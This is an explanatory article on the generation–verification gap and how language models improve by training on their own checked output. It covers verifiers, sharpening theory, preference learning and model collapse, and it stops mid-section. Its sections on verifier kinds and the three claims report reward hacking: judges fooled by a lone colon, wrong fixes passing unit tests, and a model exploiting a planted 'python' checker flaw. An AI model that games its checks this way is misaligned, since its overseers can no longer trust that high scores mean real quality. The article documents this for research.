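# The generation–verification gap and the self-improvement of language models

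## Generating, checking and training on what passes

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text and samples from those probabilities to produce answers. Developers first train it on text that people wrote. They can then train it further on its own output, and under some conditions it gets better at mathematics, programming or prose without any new human writing. Researchers call this self-improvement. Repeated training on unfiltered model output can also ruin quality and variety, a failure known as model collapse, so most methods check the answers before training on them.

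The usual explanation for why checking helps is that judging an answer is easier than producing one. A model that recognizes its own good answers more reliably than it writes them can still learn from itself. The generation–verification gap measures that advantage. On a common view, self-improvement depends on the gap and stops when it closes, which would limit how far models can improve without outside help. The gap therefore also comes up in arguments about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems and each gain helps produce the next.

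The loop itself is simple:

1. The model, in its role as generator, produces several answers to each problem, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. A verifier scores them. It may be a proof checker, an answer key, another model, or the same model with a different prompt.
3. The training program keeps the answers that pass, or gives high-scoring answers more weight.
4. The model trains on the result, and the loop starts again with the updated model.

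Rejection sampling keeps only the answers that pass and trains the model on them. Reinforcement learning does something similar in smaller steps, making high-scoring answers more probable and the rest less so. When an automatic correctness check supplies the score, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The loop is closed if every score comes from the model being trained.

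Researchers used this approach in games before applying it to language models. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, taught a network to play the board game Hex by "expert iteration". A slow tree search found better moves than the network would have picked, the network learned to imitate them, and the improved network then guided the next search. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, described a Go program that started from random play and, after three days of games against itself, beat an earlier champion-level version 100–0. The rules of both games settle who won, whereas there is no such definitive test for an essay.

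### Defining the gap

The formal definition comes from Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*:

$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J(f[w(\hat u_g)]) - J(f)$$

The generator $f$ gives each possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability $f(y \mid x)$. Every answer has a true quality $u(x,y)$, which for a maths problem is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. $J(f)$ is the average true quality of the answers that $f$ produces on the task, which is the same as accuracy when answers are either right or wrong.

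The verifier $g$ gives the score $\hat u_g(x,y)$, where the hat marks it as a stand-in for the true quality. The function $w$ turns scores into weights. In rejection sampling, $w$ is 1 at or above some threshold and 0 below it. A common form of reinforcement learning corresponds to the softer $w(s)=\exp(s/\beta)$, where a smaller $\beta$ makes differences in score count for more. The reweighted generator, $f[w(\hat u_g)]$, comes from multiplying each answer's probability by its weight and then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one.

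The gap is the average quality after filtering minus the average quality before. Anyone with the correct answers (the ground truth) can measure it for an existing model without any training. When $f$ and $g$ are the same model, it is the gap under self-verification.

Song and colleagues illustrate this with a word problem about a babysitter's pay and five sampled answers, three of them right. The verifier passes two of the right answers and rejects the third, and it also passes a wrong answer that includes a made-up bonus. Accuracy rises from 60% among all five answers to 66.7% among the three that pass, a gap of 6.7 points, even though two of the verifier's five verdicts are wrong.

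Improvement then needs three things, according to Song and colleagues. The outputs must vary in quality, since a model that always gives the same answer leaves nothing to select. Verification must be informative, and this is what the gap measures. And training must be faithful, so that the new model $f_{t+1}$ comes close to the filtered version of the old model $f_t$. If training loses at most $\varepsilon$ in average quality, then

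$$J(f_{t+1}) - J(f_t) \ge \mathrm{gap}(f_t,g) - \varepsilon.$$

Anthony and colleagues had made much the same point about Hex in words, writing that progress depends on how much better the search plays than the network and how closely the network then matches the search.

### One round with numbers

Take a model that is right 40% of the time, and a verifier that accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 400 are right and 320 of those pass. Of the 600 wrong ones, 180 pass. That leaves 500 accepted answers, of which 320, or 64%, are right. The gap is 24 points. If training is imperfect and loses 4 of them, the new model is right 60% of the time. (The sum treats all problems as equally hard. With a mixed set, a filter across the whole pool would also tilt the training data towards easy problems, whereas the formal definition reweights answers within each problem.)

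Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, use the same arithmetic under the name "verifier gain": the share of accepted answers that are right, minus the generator's accuracy. Writing $a$ for accuracy, $t$ for the share of right answers accepted and $e$ for the share of wrong answers accepted, it comes to

$$\mathrm{gap} = \frac{a(1-a)(t-e)}{at+(1-a)e}.$$

As long as the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, the sign depends only on $t-e$. A verifier helps if it is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one, a condition that can be very easy to meet. In the example, $t-e$ is 0.5. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the same boundary for a simplified model of reinforcement learning: accuracy rises when $t-e$ is positive, drifts when it is zero and collapses when it is negative.

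A verifier can be correct less often and still produce a larger gap. A much stricter verifier that accepts only 20% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones judges 67% of answers correctly, compared with 74% for the original verifier, because it rejects so many right ones. But 87% of the answers it accepts are right, and the gap nearly doubles, to 47 points. It accepts fewer than one answer in ten, so the model has to sample more.

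For the same reason, the claim that models are "better at checking than at solving" can mislead. *Hard2Verify* (2025) finds that, on difficult mathematics, models consistently judge a larger share of solution steps correctly than they write correctly. This is encouraging but does not by itself establish a gap. A model that writes 40% of its steps correctly could reject all of them and be right in 60% of its verdicts, but those verdicts would be useless for filtering.

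Papers in this literature also often report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. It measures how often a verifier has a correct answer to find. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If the example model's answers are independent, its pass@5 is $1-0.6^5$, about 92%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) points out that plugging a measured pass@1 into this formula underestimates pass@k. The standard remedy is to sample a larger pool of $n$ answers and compute the chance that $k$ of them, picked at random without replacement, include a correct one.

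Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, define the generation–verification gap differently, as pass@k minus the success rate of the answer the verifier selects. A large gap in this sense is bad, because it means the verifier often failed to pick a right answer when the model had generated one. The example model, choosing at random among whichever of its five answers pass, would succeed about 62% of the time and have a gap of 30 points. Here the term always has Song and colleagues' meaning, in which a large gap is good.

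### Why checking may be easier than producing

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) separates three sources of the asymmetry, of which the best understood is computational. Solving a Sudoku requires searching through many candidates, while checking a finished grid only requires reading its rows, columns and boxes. For Sudoku of arbitrary size, solving is NP-hard (the worst-case running time of every known method grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid), while checking takes polynomial time.

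With facts, checking an answer takes recognition, while generating one takes recall. A model asked "Is Paris the capital of France?" only has to choose between yes and no, but to answer "What is the capital of France?" it has to pick the right name out of its whole vocabulary. Checking may lose this advantage as training continues. When Davidson and colleagues trained models on invented facts, the models could confirm a fact before they could supply it, but the two abilities usually converged with enough exposure.

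Verification can also be a matter of taste. Many readers who don't write stories can tell a good one from a dull one. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), models compared their own stories in pairs and selected the one with the most wins. The selected story was on average better than a single attempt, as judged by GPT-5.2, a stronger language model, so the result partly measures whether the two models' tastes agree.

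Not every task is easier to check than to do. Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* points out that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Wei also notes that people can make checking easier by preparing in advance, for example by writing an answer key for a hard competition problem or a good set of tests for a program. Even when a task is easier to check than to do, a particular model may not be better at checking it. Song and colleagues found that most models they tried had no generation–verification gap even on small Sudokus.

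### Kinds of verifier

The most useful way to compare verifiers is by how hard it is for a bad answer to pass. The verifiers below are listed roughly from most to least trustworthy, with error rates from *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies.

1. Proof checkers such as Lean, which test mechanically whether a formal proof establishes a formal statement. What remains is the risk that the statement does not capture the intended problem. When one system translated ordinary answers into formal statements and then proved them, 84.5% of what it accepted was right.
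2. Answer keys, with a rule that compares the model's final answer to the correct one. In mathematics at least 99% of what they accept is right, but on average they reject 7% to 14% of correct answers, often over notation ("0.5" where the key has "1/2"). They also pass right answers reached by bad reasoning.
3. Unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs. These tend to let errors through. On 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software repairs, an automated attacker found a known-wrong fix that passed.
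4. Other models, either trained to score answers (reward models) or prompted to act as judges. On a set of competition problems one such verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, not far from the invented verifier above. Some judges can be made to approve a response that consists of a single colon.
5. The model's own opinion, whether it grades its answers or simply treats its most frequent answer as correct. In one study the most frequent answer was wrong on 26% of those competition problems and on 73% of a harder set. Nothing independent is there to catch a mistake that the model makes consistently.

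Ranking verifiers by their accuracy on a fixed set of answers would give a different order. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that model-based verifiers were more accurate than rule-based ones in such tests but more open to reward hacking, in which training raises the score without raising the quality it was meant to measure. Gupta and Joshi likewise conclude that how often a verifier makes errors matters less than whether the model being trained can learn to trigger them.

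### Three claims that need separate evidence

"Self-improvement depends on the gap" can mean at least three things, and they can be true or false independently.

A gap is enough for improvement in a single round with faithful training, as the inequality above shows. This is much less certain over many rounds, because the gap describes the model's current answers, and training changes them. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers planted a flaw in an answer checker so that it could pass wrong answers containing the word "python". The model learned to exploit the flaw and finished with 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% when trained with the sound checker.

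*Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026) challenges the claim that a model needs a generation–verification gap to improve itself. Zhang, Bai and colleagues trained a model on its own programs without checking whether any of them worked, and its accuracy on a coding benchmark rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) reports that training on a model's own outputs can also hurt, and that strong self-verification brings further gains. Defenders of the claim could argue that Zhang and colleagues' sampling settings acted as a filter because they discarded improbable words. But if that counts as verification, it is hard to see what result could refute the claim.

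**Improvement ends when the gap closes.** Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) assume this in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*. In their equations, the gap drives progress, and the abilities to solve and to verify both level off. Song and colleagues saw the gap nearly vanish within two or three rounds.

How far accuracy rises over repeated rounds depends on whether the verifier repeats its mistakes. Suppose the example verifier accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, with random, independent mistakes each round. If training makes the model reproduce the mix of accepted answers exactly, accuracy rises from 40% to 64%, 83%, 93% and on towards 100%. If the verifier instead accepts the same wrong answers every time, the model produces only accepted answers after one round. A second round of filtering then removes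 nothing, so accuracy stays at 64%. An answer key that never accepts a wrong answer avoids this, but it can't help with problems the model never gets right.

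## Theory: how checking can add skill without new information

Information theory seems to rule out any improvement in a closed loop. If a procedure computes $Z$ from $Y$ without looking at $X$, then $Z$ cannot carry more information about $X$ than $Y$ does:

$$I(X;Z)\le I(X;Y).$$

Let $X$ be the correct answers to some problems, $Y$ the model, and $Z$ the same model after training on outputs that it filtered itself. No step of this process uses $X$, so by the data-processing inequality, $Z$ contains no more information about $X$ than $Y$ did. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) uses the inequality to prove that a chain of verifiers drawing on the same evidence, however long, can't be more reliable than the best decision based on that evidence.

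Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept the inequality but argue that the gain is computational. The number 8,633 already determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, so factoring it adds no information in the information-theoretic sense. Finding the factors still takes work, while checking them takes one multiplication. Similarly, a model may be able to score a good answer with little computation but rarely produce it, and training can reduce the computation needed to produce it. This is consistent with Aksu's ceiling, which limits the best possible decision, because a model's actual answers can fall far below that limit.

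The reply covers only questions whose answers follow from information the model already has. A model that was never given a person's date of birth can't recover it by checking its own guesses. The objection doesn't apply to checking against an answer key, because the key adds information from outside the model.

### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues call the process sharpening: training that moves a model's probability towards answers it already rates highly. The rating, or self-reward, can be any score that comes from the model alone, including its verdict when prompted to act as a judge. Their theorems use the simplest candidate, the log-probability of the whole answer,

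$$r(x,y)=\log f(y\mid x),$$

where $f$ is the model before training.

Computing this score takes one pass through the model and a sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens (the words or word fragments the model produces one at a time). But finding the answer with the highest score is NP-hard in the worst case. Suppose a model begins with token A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. After A, it spreads its probability evenly over ten continuations, so each of those answers gets 6%. After B, one continuation gets 90%, which gives that answer 36%. Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step, starts with A and misses an answer six times as likely as the one it returns. Huang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding always finds the most likely answer if that answer has more than half the probability, so sharpening only needs to raise the answer's probability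 above one half.

They analyze two ways of doing so. The first is best-of-$N$ sampling followed by fine-tuning, a form of rejection sampling in which the model generates $N$ answers to each of $n$ prompts and is fine-tuned on the highest-scoring answer to each. The compute-heavy search happens once, during training, and afterwards the model needs only one sample per prompt.

The second is reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The new model $q$ maximizes

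$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[\log f(y\mid x)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,f),$$

where the KL divergence measures how far $q$ has moved from $f$. The exact solution is $q(y\mid x)\propto f(y\mid x)^{1+1/\beta}$. It is the reweighted generator from the definition of the gap, with $\log f$ as the verifier's score and $\exp(s/\beta)$ as the weight. With $\beta=1/3$ every answer's probability goes to the fourth power before rescaling, and the 36% answer in the example rises to 99%.

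Raising each token's probability to the fourth power, as lowering a model's sampling "temperature" can do, gives a different result. In the example, it would choose A 84% of the time. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) proves that no such token-by-token shortcut can match the whole-answer version in general, because the right choice of token depends on what can follow it.

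### Why rare answers are expensive

Best-of-$N$ can only select an answer the model has sampled. If the best answer has a probability of 1 in 1,000, then 100 samples include it $1-0.999^{100}$ of the time, or about 10%. The chance rises to 63% with 1,000 samples and 95% with 3,000. When the samples don't include the best answer, the program keeps the best one among them, and the model trains on that instead.

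How much probability a model already gives to good answers is its coverage. Huang and colleagues measure it by

$$C=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{f(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right],$$

where $y^*(x)$ is the likeliest answer to prompt $x$. A large $C$ means poor coverage, and the hardest prompts dominate it. If the likeliest answer has a probability of 1 in 10 on half the prompts and 1 in 1,000 on the rest, $C$ is 505.

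Their guarantee for best-of-$N$ with fine-tuning counts a prompt as a failure if the trained model gives its likeliest answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. Up to a constant factor, the share of failures is at most

$$\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\rho)}{\delta n}+\frac{C}{N^*},\qquad N=N^*\log(2/\delta).$$

Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could produce, and $\rho$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. More prompts shrink the first term, and more samples per prompt shrink the second. To reduce the share of failures to $\epsilon$, the total number of samples must be roughly proportional to $C\log|\Pi|/\epsilon^2$. A matching lower bound shows that, in the worst case, no method that draws a fixed number of answers per prompt and computes their probabilities can do much better. Adapting the number of answers to each prompt improves the $1/\epsilon^2$ factor to $1/\epsilon$.

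The reinforcement-learning version needs only two answers per prompt, but its guarantee also scales with a stricter form of coverage, and it requires one answer to be clearly more likely than the others. If the two likeliest answers have probabilities of 30% and 29%, their log-probabilities differ by only 0.03, and training has to be very precise to separate them. Best-of-$N$ picks the more likely one once it has sampled both.

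Even with a perfect external checker, answers that a model rarely produces take many samples to find. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) gives a bound for best-of-$N$ under any reward between 0 and 1. If the model is at least $1/M$ times as likely as a target system to produce most of the target's answers, then $2M\log(1/\varepsilon)$ samples are enough to bring its reward close to the target's. With $M=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, that is about 6,000 samples per prompt. The difficulty of finding rare answers is one reason for the dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

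Exploration can reduce the dependence on coverage. Plain sampling treats answers as unrelated to each other, whereas an exploring algorithm uses the scores of answers it has seen to choose which unfamiliar ones to try. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with models in which a weighted sum of $d$ known features of an answer determines its probability. An algorithm with an exploration bonus can sharpen such a model with a number of samples polynomial in $d$, while best-of-$N$ may need exponentially many. The example is artificial, since anyone who could see the weights could sharpen the model by multiplying them all by a constant.

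The theorem also covers only the number of samples, not the computation between them. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, analyze the two separately for the same kind of model with an external reward. The number of scored answers can stay small even when coverage is poor, but every algorithm in their framework must draw a number of answers that grows with the coverage coefficient, up to a cap that depends on $\beta$. Exploration therefore helps most when scoring an answer takes more time or money than generating one, as with human graders or slow proof checkers.

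### When the likeliest answer is the right one

Huang and colleagues' theorems all concern the model's most likely answer. The whole argument depends on the assumption that this answer is also a good one.

Tomihari and Sato work out what happens without it. Let $R(\alpha)$ be the average true quality of answers to one prompt after raising the model's probabilities to the power $\alpha$ and rescaling. Then

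$$\frac{dR}{d\alpha}=\mathrm{Cov}(u,\log f),$$

where $u$ is true quality and the covariance is over answers from the sharpened model. Sharpening a little further raises quality if better answers tend to be likelier, and lowers it if they tend to be less likely.

Suppose a model gives the three possible answers to a problem probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Sharpening raises these to the fourth power and rescales them to sum to 100%. If the first answer is right, accuracy rises from 50% to 87%. If the second is right, accuracy falls from 30% to 11%, because the model now gives 87% to the wrong first answer. On an even mix of the two kinds of problem, average accuracy rises from 40% to 49%, and stronger sharpening can never raise it above 50%.

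Likelihood often tracked correctness when Huang and colleagues tested real models. They drew up to 50 answers per problem from small and mid-sized models on mathematics, logic and science questions, and selected the most likely one. This beat ordinary sampling for every pair of model and task. It beat greedy decoding, a harder baseline, for only some pairs, but every model had at least one task where it did. Most of the improvement came within the first 10 or 20 samples.

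More samples sometimes made the results worse. For weak models, likelihood was a poor guide to correctness. With GPT-3.5 on school mathematics, selecting by likelihood favored short answers, because each extra token lowers an answer's total probability. These short answers left out the reasoning the model needed.

Models fine-tuned on the selected answers kept some of the gain. Relative to the original model's greedy accuracy, Phi-3.5-Mini improved by 19% on the MATH competition problems, 12% on a logic task and 2% on school mathematics. Mistral-7B improved by 9% on MATH, though results varied widely between runs. These figures use the best checkpoint from each run, so they somewhat overstate the improvement.

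Tomihari and Sato found larger effects with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics. Sampling from an approximation to the fourth-power distribution raised its accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 51% to 71%. They then trained the model on such samples from 500 other problems, and it reached 64% with ordinary sampling and 72% at low temperature. The untrained model had already reached 68% at low temperature, which requires no training, so training added only about four points at that setting. They also could not rule out that Qwen had seen the benchmark during its original training, in which case likelihood might track correctness because the model had memorized answers.

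Their control experiment isolated the assumption by applying the same sampling procedure to a model with random weights. The model assigned higher probability to the resulting answers, but its accuracy stayed at zero. Training experiments that use confidence as a reward have shown a milder form of the same failure.

Log-probability also scores each answer in isolation, but a method can instead judge answers together. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, explain improvement without feedback as a search for the most compressible and mutually predictable set of behaviors across many contexts. They prove that, among methods that favor short descriptions, this one optimizes a lower bound on worst-case accuracy when its starting assumptions come from a pretrained model. An answer that looks likely by itself could be rejected under this criterion if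 it conflicts with the model's other answers. But a consistent set of errors can be compressible too, so coherence also has to track truth for the search to improve accuracy.

### Simple verifiers and complicated generators

A similar puzzle arises when the labels come from people. Developers often have pairs of answers labeled with which one a person preferred. They can train the model directly on the pairs, most commonly by direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. Or they can first train a reward model on the pairs, then use it to score new answers during reinforcement learning. By the data-processing inequality, this extra step can't add information about what people prefer, yet the second method usually works better in practice.

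Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that training directly on preferences and training through a reward model should produce the same result if the reward model and the generator can represent equivalent sets of functions and optimization is perfect. They compared the two methods on summarizing posts, using Pythia models with the same starting checkpoint, human preferences and optimizer. To train through the reward model, they had the language model write 25 summaries per post, ranked them with the reward model, and used the top and bottom ones as a new training pair. GPT-4o, acting as judge, still clearly preferred the summaries from this method. Training through the reward model even improved a model that had already trained directly on the same preferences.

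Swamy and colleagues went through five existing or plausible explanations:

| Proposed advantage of the detour | Evidence against it as the full explanation |
|---|---|
| Fresh samples are valuable in themselves | Their labels come from a reward model trained on the old data, so they add no information |
| It keeps the model closer to its starting point | Both routes used the same penalty, and the difference remained |
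| Extra samples make optimization easier | Nearly tripling the prompts for fresh samples barely helped |
| Reward models benefit more from varied data | The detour still improved the directly trained model when all the data came from a single model |
| Reward models generalize better to unfamiliar answers | They do, but they are also better on familiar ones, which itself needs explaining |

Their own explanation is that the rule behind the preferences is simpler than the behavior that satisfies it. In their example of a maze, a few successful paths are enough to teach that a good path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, whereas learning to navigate directly requires learning the right move at every junction. If neural networks need fewer examples to learn simpler functions, the reward model will learn the simple rule, and reinforcement learning then only has to search among generators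 that are optimal for some simple rule.

This answer to the inequality differs from that of Huang and colleagues. The advantage here is statistical, because favoring simple rules makes up for limited data, and it would disappear with unlimited preference data.

If this explanation is right, the detour should stop helping when the verifier is no simpler than the generator. Swamy and colleagues tested this by cutting the summaries to two words, which makes generating easier. The detour's advantage shrank to about one percentage point at most. They also replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. Anyone who knew the reference well enough to compute that score could write out the reference itself. With ROUGE-L, the detour brought no improvement, although another pass of direct training brought a little.

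Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove that such a statistical advantage can exist. In their construction, an answer has $d$ features, of which only $k$ affect its quality. With $n$ comparisons, the error of direct training is at least of order $d/n$, while a reward model that exploits the sparsity can reach about $k\log d/n$. With 1,000 features, five of which matter, these rates differ by a factor of about 29, ignoring constants. They also prove that if the reward model can't represent the true preferences but the generator can represent the best behavior, direct training does at least as well as training through the reward model, and may do better.

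A model trained by DPO can also act as a verifier, scoring each answer by how much training raised its probability. Swamy and colleagues attribute the poor accuracy of such verifiers to having to learn a generator at the same time, but this step in their explanation looks weaker. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove that a model can learn to verify this way while its chance of generating a right answer grows by at most a constant factor. They trained a small model to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. It judged 99.3% of unseen pairs correctly, slightly better than a separate reward model, but generated no valid cycles.

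Razin and colleagues instead blame reliance on exact wording. In a test on simple statements of agreement and disagreement, DPO-type verifiers ranked about 2% of paraphrased pairs correctly, while ordinary reward models ranked them all correctly. This could also explain the ROUGE-L result, because relying on exact words does no harm when the score counts exact words. The two-word test is harder to explain this way, so the simple-verifier account remains plausible, though reliance on wording is a serious alternative.

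### Distance from real training

Huang and colleagues' coverage condition, taken literally, looks impossible to meet for long answers. If a model gives each of 200 tokens a probability of 90%, the whole text has a probability of less than one in a billion. They therefore extend their results to answers that are nearly as likely as the most likely one, which requires much less coverage. Coverage is also easier to achieve on real tasks, because many different texts reach the same correct result. In their experiments, 50 samples nearly always included at least one correct answer, so the weak point was often the self-reward, which failed to pick out the correct answer.

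The theorems also assume that the trained model can represent the distribution it is supposed to learn. Fine-tuning can remove the need to draw many answers in parallel, but it can't in general remove the need for a long chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the last.

Finally, the scorer in these theorems is the original model, which stays fixed while the new one trains. In the repeated loop, the updated model does the scoring, so the scores change along with the answers. A guarantee of reaching the answers that the original model scores highest doesn't imply that the answers the updated model scores highest will be any better.

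## Theory: when the improvement stops

Suppose 40% of a model's answers are right, 40% are errors that the verifier always catches, and 20% are errors that it never catches. If training exactly reproduces the mix of accepted answers, one round raises accuracy to 67%. Later rounds add nothing, as in the earlier example of a verifier that repeats its mistakes. The gap is now zero, although a third of the answers are still wrong.

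If the verifier catches some errors only part of the time, the loop improves more slowly but ends at the same accuracy. For example, if it catches the first group of errors half the time, at random, accuracy rises from 40% to 50%, then 57%, then 62%, and still approaches 67%. The ceiling is $a/(a+h)$, where $a$ is the initial share of answers that are right and $h$ is the initial share that are wrong but always pass.

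Rejecting right answers can do more damage. Suppose again that the verifier always catches the first group of errors, but that it also rejects a random 10% of right answers in every round. Accuracy then peaks at 64% after one round, falls to 62% after two, and drops below the original 40% after eleven. In the first round the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and only a third of wrong ones, so accuracy rises. After that, only errors it can't detect are left, so it accepts every wrong answer but still only 90% of right ones, and accuracy falls with each round.

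In this calculation, improvement levels off because the generator and the verifier share some errors, which is likely when one model plays both roles. Repeating the check and taking a vote removes random errors but not shared ones. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier work that found smaller gains from self-verification when the generator and verifier are similar.

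Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) found an extreme case in *Beyond Model Collapse*. They trained a small transformer to compute eigenvalues, a set of numbers that characterize a matrix. The model's greedy answer was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of matrices. When a search kept 50 candidate answers, at least one was that accurate for 60.4% of matrices, so a perfect verifier could have tripled the accuracy. The candidate that the model itself rated likeliest was that accurate for 19.2%.

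### The solver–verifier equations

Sun and colleagues try to describe the whole curve, from the first round to the plateau. Their "solver" is the model answering once. Their "verifier" is the same model sampling 16 answers, grading them, dropping the ones with low grades, and choosing the remaining answer with the highest probability per token. They score both by uncertainty, the average of $-\log f(y\mid x)$ over the answers, so lower is better. With $U_s$ for the solver's uncertainty and $U_v$ for the verifier's,

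$$\frac{dU_s}{dt}=-\alpha E,\qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt}=-\beta E,\qquad E=k(U_s-U_v)-b.$$

Time $t$ counts passes through the training prompts. The gap drives both improvements through $E$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how strongly each side responds. If $\alpha>\beta$, the solver catches up with the verifier. The gap then shrinks in proportion to $e^{-k(\alpha-\beta)t}$ towards $b/k$, and the solver levels off at

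$$U_s(\infty)=U_s(0)-\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-\beta}\left(U_s(0)-U_v(0)-\frac{b}{k}\right).$$

In an example with $\alpha=2$, $k=1$ and $b=0$, the solver starts at 2.0 and the verifier at 1.7. If $\beta=1$, the solver falls by 0.6 and the verifier by 0.3, so both end at 1.4. If $\beta=1.5$, the verifier stays ahead for longer and both end at 0.8. A verifier that improves faster therefore lets both models improve further before they stop, although the gap takes twice as long to halve. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar effect, in which a verifier trained with the help of reference solutions got a stalled generator improving again.

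Improvement can stop before the gap closes. With $\beta=1$ and $b=0.1$, the solver ends at 1.6 and the verifier at 1.5. The model still selects better answers than it writes, at least by this measure, but $E$ has reached zero.

These equations are fitted rather than derived. Sun and colleagues call the approach phenomenological and borrow its form from potential energy in physics. For one model, Phi-4-mini, exponential curves explained more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty over ten passes. But many processes that level off look roughly exponential, and the theory does not predict $\alpha$ or $\beta$ before training starts. The equations can also give impossible answers. With $\beta=1.8$ in the example, the solver would end at an uncertainty of $-1$, which would require probabilities above 100%.

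A more serious problem is that $U$ measures the model's confidence, not its accuracy. Training minimizes $U_v$ directly, so a fall in uncertainty is weak evidence of improvement. For most pairs of model and dataset, accuracy rose as uncertainty fell, with correlations below $-0.8$, but for Phi-3.5-mini on competition mathematics the correlation was about $+0.17$. With one of the two grading methods, Phi-3.5-mini and Phi-3-mini became more confident and less accurate after several passes. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models were choosing wrong answers with high confidence, which is another instance of the shared-error problem.

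They also tested the claim about the ceiling by replacing some of the selected answers with answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3. In all four combinations of model and dataset, final solver accuracy moved in the same direction as initial verifier accuracy, but not in proportion. On competition mathematics, a 5.9-point increase in Phi-4-mini's verifier accuracy raised its final solver accuracy by 1.2 points, while a 1.0-point increase for Llama-3.2-3B raised its final solver accuracy by 3.4 points.

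A loss of variety in the models' answers may explain part of the plateau. As training went on, pass@k rose for small $k$ but fell slightly for large $k$, which suggests that the models were producing fewer distinct answers and leaving the verifier fewer to select from.

### Model collapse and imperfect filters

Model collapse comes from small losses that add up when nothing filters the output. A model that learns a single number from 100 noisy measurements, each with variance 1, has an average squared error of 0.01. If it then generates 100 new measurements around its own estimate and learns from those, it adds another 0.01 of error, and after 40 such rounds the total is 0.41. Variety disappears in a similar way. An answer with a probability of 1% is missing from a sample of 100 about 37% of the time, and a model trained only on that sample is unlikely to produce it again.

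Feng and colleagues ask how good a verifier must be to prevent it. In their theorem a generator attaches one of two labels to each example, and a new classifier trains on the labels that pass. As before, the verifier accepts a share $t$ of right labels and a share $e$ of wrong ones. With unlimited data, the new classifier is always right if the generator's error rate is below

$$p_\star=\frac{1}{1+e/t},$$

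and always wrong if the error rate is above it. The condition amounts to having more right labels than wrong ones among those that pass. A verifier with $t=0.8$ and $e=0.3$ has $p_\star=0.73$, so it could rescue a generator that is wrong 60% of the time.

The opening arithmetic gave a ceiling of 67%, whereas this theorem guarantees 100%, because the classifier here learns a simple rule from many examples and scattered errors cancel out once they are in the minority. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* that treating a generator's mistakes as random label noise is unrealistic. Taken literally, the theorem also makes verification unnecessary for any generator that is right more than half the time, since accepting everything gives $p_\star=0.5$.

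$p_\star$ did better as a way of ranking verifiers. Feng and colleagues trained new transformers on up to 10 million answers from their eigenvalue model, the generator. Without filtering, the new models did worse than the generator despite having 50 times as much data. With a perfect filter, accuracy nearly doubled. The break-even point was around $p_\star=0.65$, equivalent to a verifier that keeps every right answer and lets through just over half of the wrong ones. The generator was wrong about 80% of the time, so the theorem's cut-off would have been 0.8.

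In a test on news summaries, a stronger model did not make a better filter. Llama-2 wrote the summaries, and either Llama-2 or a fine-tuned Llama-3 selected those to which it assigned the highest probability. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but its selections were about as useful for training as random ones. Training on Llama-2's own selections produced a model better than the original. A verifier's scores therefore have to correlate with quality on the particular generator's output, and using a different model as the verifier does not ensure this. The result doesn't clearly show that a model can improve in a closed loop, because selection also used news articles that Llama-2 had not trained on.

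### Where repeated filtering leads

Yi and colleagues follow the loop over many rounds in linear regression, where the model is a list of coefficients $\theta$ and the true answer to a question $x$ is $x^\top\theta^\star$ plus noise. The verifier has its own estimate of the coefficients, $\theta_c$, which they call its "knowledge center". It accepts a generated answer $y$ if

$$|y-x^\top\theta_c|\le r\lVert x\rVert+\sigma_c,$$

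where a smaller $r$ makes it stricter and $\sigma_c$ allows for noise. The distance between $\theta_c$ and the truth is the verifier's bias.

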